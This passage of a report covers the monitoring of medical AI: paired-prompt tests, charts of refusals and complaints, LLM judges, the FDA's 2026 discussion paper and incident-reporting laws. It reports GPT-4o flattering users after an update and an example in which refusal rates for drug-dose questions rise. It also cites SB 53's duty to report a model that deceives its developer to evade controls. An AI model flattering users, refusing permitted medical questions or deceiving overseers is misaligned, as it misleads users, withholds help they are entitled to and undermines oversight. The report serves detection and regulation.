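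A product can go further and leave the medical decision to fixed rules. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc's software, cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. Yet a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. Innolitics and the spokesperson may disagree about whether such a hybrid counts as a generative AI device.

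Rules that check free text catch only obvious errors. In August 2025, a server misconfiguration caused Anthropic's Claude models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic then added tests for unexpected characters. Such a test works like a rule that rejects a predicted risk of 2,000%, and it would miss a fluent sentence recommending the wrong dose.

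Developers can also test whether the model itself flags bad data. The FDA is considering a set of tests that would include unit conversions, weight-based doses, and implausible values. A tester could give a model Ruth's mistyped weight of 150 kg along with last month's 68 kg, ask for a dose, and check whether the answer mentions the conflict.

### Paired prompts

For general-purpose AI, a directional test is a pair of prompts that differ in one fact. In an invented example, the first prompt is from a 45-year-old who hit their head on a cupboard this morning, has a mild headache and asks what to do. The second is identical except that the person takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Warfarin raises the risk of bleeding inside the skull, so the model should be more likely to tell the second person to go to hospital at once.

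A sepsis model normally gives the same score for the same data, so testing a patient takes one pair of scores. A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a single pair provides little evidence. Suppose it recommends hospital in 30% of its answers to the first prompt and 22% of its answers to the second, when the rate should have risen. If the tester asks each question once, the two recommendations will be the same 61% of the time, differ in the wrong direction 23% of the time and differ in the right direction 15% of the time.

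The tester therefore has to repeat each prompt and compare the rates. With n answers to each prompt and an average rate of 26%, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(2 × 0.26 × 0.74 / n)

With 100 answers each, the standard error is 6.2 percentage points, so a fall of 8 points is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 1,000 answers each, the standard error is 2.0 points, so the same fall is about four standard errors and is almost certainly real.

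The result might still be due to the wording of one sentence. The tester should reword the prompts, put the facts in a different order and try other injuries. The FDA's proposed tests likewise include repeated runs, paraphrases and changes in the order of inputs. Someone must also classify thousands of answers. If another language model does this, it should see the answers without the questions, because the word "warfarin" in a question could influence its classification.

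*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) used paired prompts to test nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case appeared in 32 versions that differed only in details such as race, income or housing, and the models produced over 1.7 million outputs. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income.

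In most of these pairs, both prompts were expected to produce the same output. Clinicians still need to decide in advance whether the output should change, because a detail such as homelessness can affect which treatment is safe. The study is strong evidence that paired prompts can find faults in general-purpose models. There appears to be no published example of a hospital or developer running clinical pairs like these continuously on a model in use.

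### Charts of refusals, corrections and complaints

A general-purpose model has no alert rate, but its developer can measure the rates of refusals, user corrections and complaints. Control charts can track these rates as they track alert rates, because measuring them doesn't require outcome data.

General-purpose AI poses a different problem from a hospital ward because its large number of users makes the usual control limits too narrow. If a model handles a million conversations a day and refuses 2% of requests, the three-standard-deviation limits for the daily refusal rate are 1.96% and 2.04%. The start of the school holidays could change the mix of questions enough to cross them. The developer would have to set limits from the variation between ordinary days and chart different uses separately. Suppose questions about drug doses make up 1% of conversations, and their refusal rate rises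 from 2% to 10%. The overall rate would rise only to 2.08%, but a separate chart for dose questions would signal the change the same day.

Anthropic's 2025 faults show that user complaints can signal a problem and that a company can miss the signal. On 5 August a routing error began sending about 0.8% of one model's requests to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations did not catch the problem. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. A complaint chart would have helped only if staff had compared it with a log of recent changes, as hospitals need to do when a laboratory changes a code.

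User approval can be misleading. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Approval ratings might therefore have shown no problem, just as a clinical model's AUROC can rise while its use harms patients.

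These cases are evidence about the raw signals, but no developer seems to have published how many faults a control chart of refusals or complaints caught, or how many false alarms it gave.

### Expert review and language models as judges

When there is no outcome to check answers against, experts can judge a sample of them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) tested a tool built on an OpenAI model at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible errors. Physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but their patients did not report significantly better outcomes. Staff from OpenAI and the clinics took part in the research.

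That study measured common errors, which are much easier to find by sampling than rare ones. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a reviewer who reads 300 random answers has only a 26% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 3,000 answers, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

Language models could read far more outputs than human reviewers can. In June 2026 the FDA began funding an 18-month project to test them as judges of radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Cognita will have several language models grade reports written by people and by AI, using data from about a million patient exams. Studies with human readers usually cover a few hundred cases, so they miss rare problems. Radiologists will review the largest disagreements and decide whether the report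 or the models' grading is wrong. The project has not yet published results.

Using several models as judges protects against mistakes that only one of them makes, but not against mistakes they all make. If every model misses the same kind of fracture, they will agree, and no radiologist will see the case. Radiologists should therefore also review a random sample of cases on which the models agree.

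The FDA is open to using language models as judges if they are independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. Cognita's position is awkward because it belongs to the Radiology Partners group, and MedTech Dive reports that a Radiology Partners subsidiary is developing software that drafts radiology reports.

Innolitics, which helps companies apply to the FDA, wants radiologists to label 1,000 reports and a language model to judge the rest, instead of having people label 10,000. It has proposed auditing such a judge against acceptance rates above 95%. A useless judge could meet that threshold. If 2% of reports contain a serious error, a judge that approves every report agrees with the radiologists 98% of the time. The share of serious errors the judge catches matters more, but 1,000 reports would contain only about 20 such errors. If the judge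 caught 18 of them, its true catch rate might be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

### Stopping a model that many products share

OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o on 28 April 2025, three days after completing its release, and the rollback took about a day. It could act quickly because it had the previous version ready and the authority to restore it. Some expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the formal tests and user ratings looked good. A hospital committee can learn from this and decide in advance how much weight to give a clinician's unease.

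A company that builds a medical product on someone else's model has less control over the model, because the developer may change it without notice and without any change to the product's settings. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of changes. In 2024, it also proposed repeating a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes. This resembles rescoring a fixed set of past patients to detect software changes, except that a language model's answers vary from night to night even when the model hasn't changed.

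Switching off a model is also more disruptive when it supports many products. A hospital might use the same model to draft letters, summarise records and check orders, and a fault in one task would not justify losing all three. With an inventory of uses, the hospital could stop only the affected one.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. It is not guidance and does not change policy. According to the FDA's page on it, the paper does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

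The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software only gives information. The advice can shift from general facts to a firm instruction during a conversation, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. Sending too many people to hospital and sending too few both count as faults.

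Before sale, the software would be tested with something like a doctor's exam and then checked in more realistic conditions, possibly through shadow deployment, in which it runs on live cases but staff don't see its output. Its performance might be compared with that of a panel of qualified clinicians or of "a median clinician in practice", in the FDA's words, quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

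The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring for devices after they are sold, summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Each has a close clinical counterpart with a similar weakness.

| Proposed monitoring | Closest clinical mechanism | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the benchmark tests periodically | Rescoring a fixed set of past patients | Questions that real users ask but the tests leave out |
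| Having clinicians review a sample of real outputs | Comparing predictions with outcomes | Rare errors |
| Watching for degradation or drift | Control charts | Faults present since launch |

The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of this monitoring, and how to divide the work among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and others.

The paper's most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The argument for this is that a test before sale covers one version of the software and one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics argues that the change would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence. Innolitics sells monitoring and regulatory services and would gain from the change, but the mapping faults in QRISK2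 and at Mayo Clinic support the argument, because no test of the model alone would have found such faults.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the exchange will happen. The FDA has said that data collected after sale could fill gaps for some devices, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this. Lenz also thinks the monitoring may require new legal powers. Current quality rules require new checks on a product already on sale when its design changes, but generative AI can drift without any discrete change.

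The exchange is a good one only if the monitoring happens and can lead to a withdrawal. The FDA already accepts a lot of uncertainty before AI devices are sold, since very few have been studied for their effect on patients. It would be safer to start with a few hospitals and add more once the monitoring has produced results.

### Files on foundation models

Many medical products will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model built by another company. The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished product rather than the foundation model alone. The model's developer could voluntarily submit a confidential file to help the FDA with this evaluation, and product makers could cite the file in their applications. According to Innolitics, the FDA would like these files to cover the training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients, and commitments to announce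 updates.

The commitment to announce updates is the most useful item for monitoring. If a product's error rate jumped the day after an update, its maker would know to check the update first. But the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and product makers would still have to prove that their own devices were safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information, and a developer that earns most of its money from other markets could decline to do so.

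### Replies to the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice differed widely. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate their own tools. But developers of these tools, like vendors of prediction models, could easily miss a hospital's mapping error.

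Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring because she considers current standards too loose. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well but that, in her experience, they don't always do so.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to test the specific tasks a device is meant to do, rather than its general "competency". This would also help monitoring, since staff can learn more from a fall in one task's score than from a fall in an overall grade. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the actual risks.

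The disagreement over new rules predates the paper. In January 2025, the device makers' group AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had sufficient tools for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Later that year, the American Hospital Association took a position between the two, suggesting that a detailed monitoring plan could help streamline clearance, according to 24x7.

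### Incident duties on AI developers

California and the European Union now require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents, whether or not anyone uses the models in medicine. California's SB 53, a 2025 law in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can comply.

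| | US medical device reports | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers, and hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | Developers of frontier models | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| What triggers a report | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | "Critical safety incidents", mostly linked to catastrophic risk or to injuries after theft or loss of control of a model | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious security breaches |
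| Usual deadline | 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | The FDA or the manufacturer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public can read | Individual reports, with some details removed | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 | No routine publication of reports |

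Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot about her cough and confusion, and it tells her to stay at home. She ends up in intensive care. SB 53 would not require a report, because her case falls far short of its definition of catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The EU's rules can require a report when one person's health is seriously harmed, but only if the developer learned about Ruth and suspected that its model had contributed. US device rules would apply only if the chatbot were legally a medical device.

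SB 53 covers one kind of event that has no counterpart in device reporting, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer must report such deception even if nobody was hurt, provided it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raised catastrophic risk. Like the duty to report some device malfunctions, this rule is meant to provide a warning before harm occurs.

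The public can't yet judge how well the new duties work. California also accepts reports from the public, but it exempts incident reports from its public records law. As with hospitals' reports to ECRI, confidentiality may encourage candour, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the reports.

Unlike device manufacturers, AI developers know how much their products are used, in their case how many conversations their models handle, so they could report an error rate instead of only a count. Neither SB 53 nor the code of practice requires them to publish a rate for ordinary errors, such as wrong medical advice.

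### The case against copying the FDA model

The FDA bases its oversight on a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview, and cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models had used one for mental health. A regulator that copied the FDA's approach could spend years on products sold for medical use while people took most of their medical questions to products it didn't cover.

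Evaluating each finished product also divides the evidence among companies. If 50 companies build on one foundation model and each sees two odd answers a month, none has much reason to investigate. The model's developer might see all 100 but have no legal duty to look for them. General-purpose AI therefore needs some monitoring of the shared model. The FDA's proposed files would support this only if developers volunteered.

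Another objection is that regulators move too slowly. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later. Formal policy on generative AI could take as long. Developers would replace their models many times in that period, so rules tied to a particular design would be out of date by the time they took effect.

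Medical device reports rarely concern implausible risk scores, so a new agency for general-purpose AI that relied mainly on incident reports would probably miss implausible outputs too.

The strongest reply is that voluntary monitoring has gaps too. TPP left its QRISK2 calculator on until a regulator intervened, and a developer whose revenue depends on a model may be just as slow to withdraw it. Regulators could copy the power to demand data and stop a product without copying the classification of every use. For example, they could require the largest developers to run a published set of paired prompts after each update and keep the results for inspection. This would be much cheaper than a clinical trial and would not depend on a user noticing the error.
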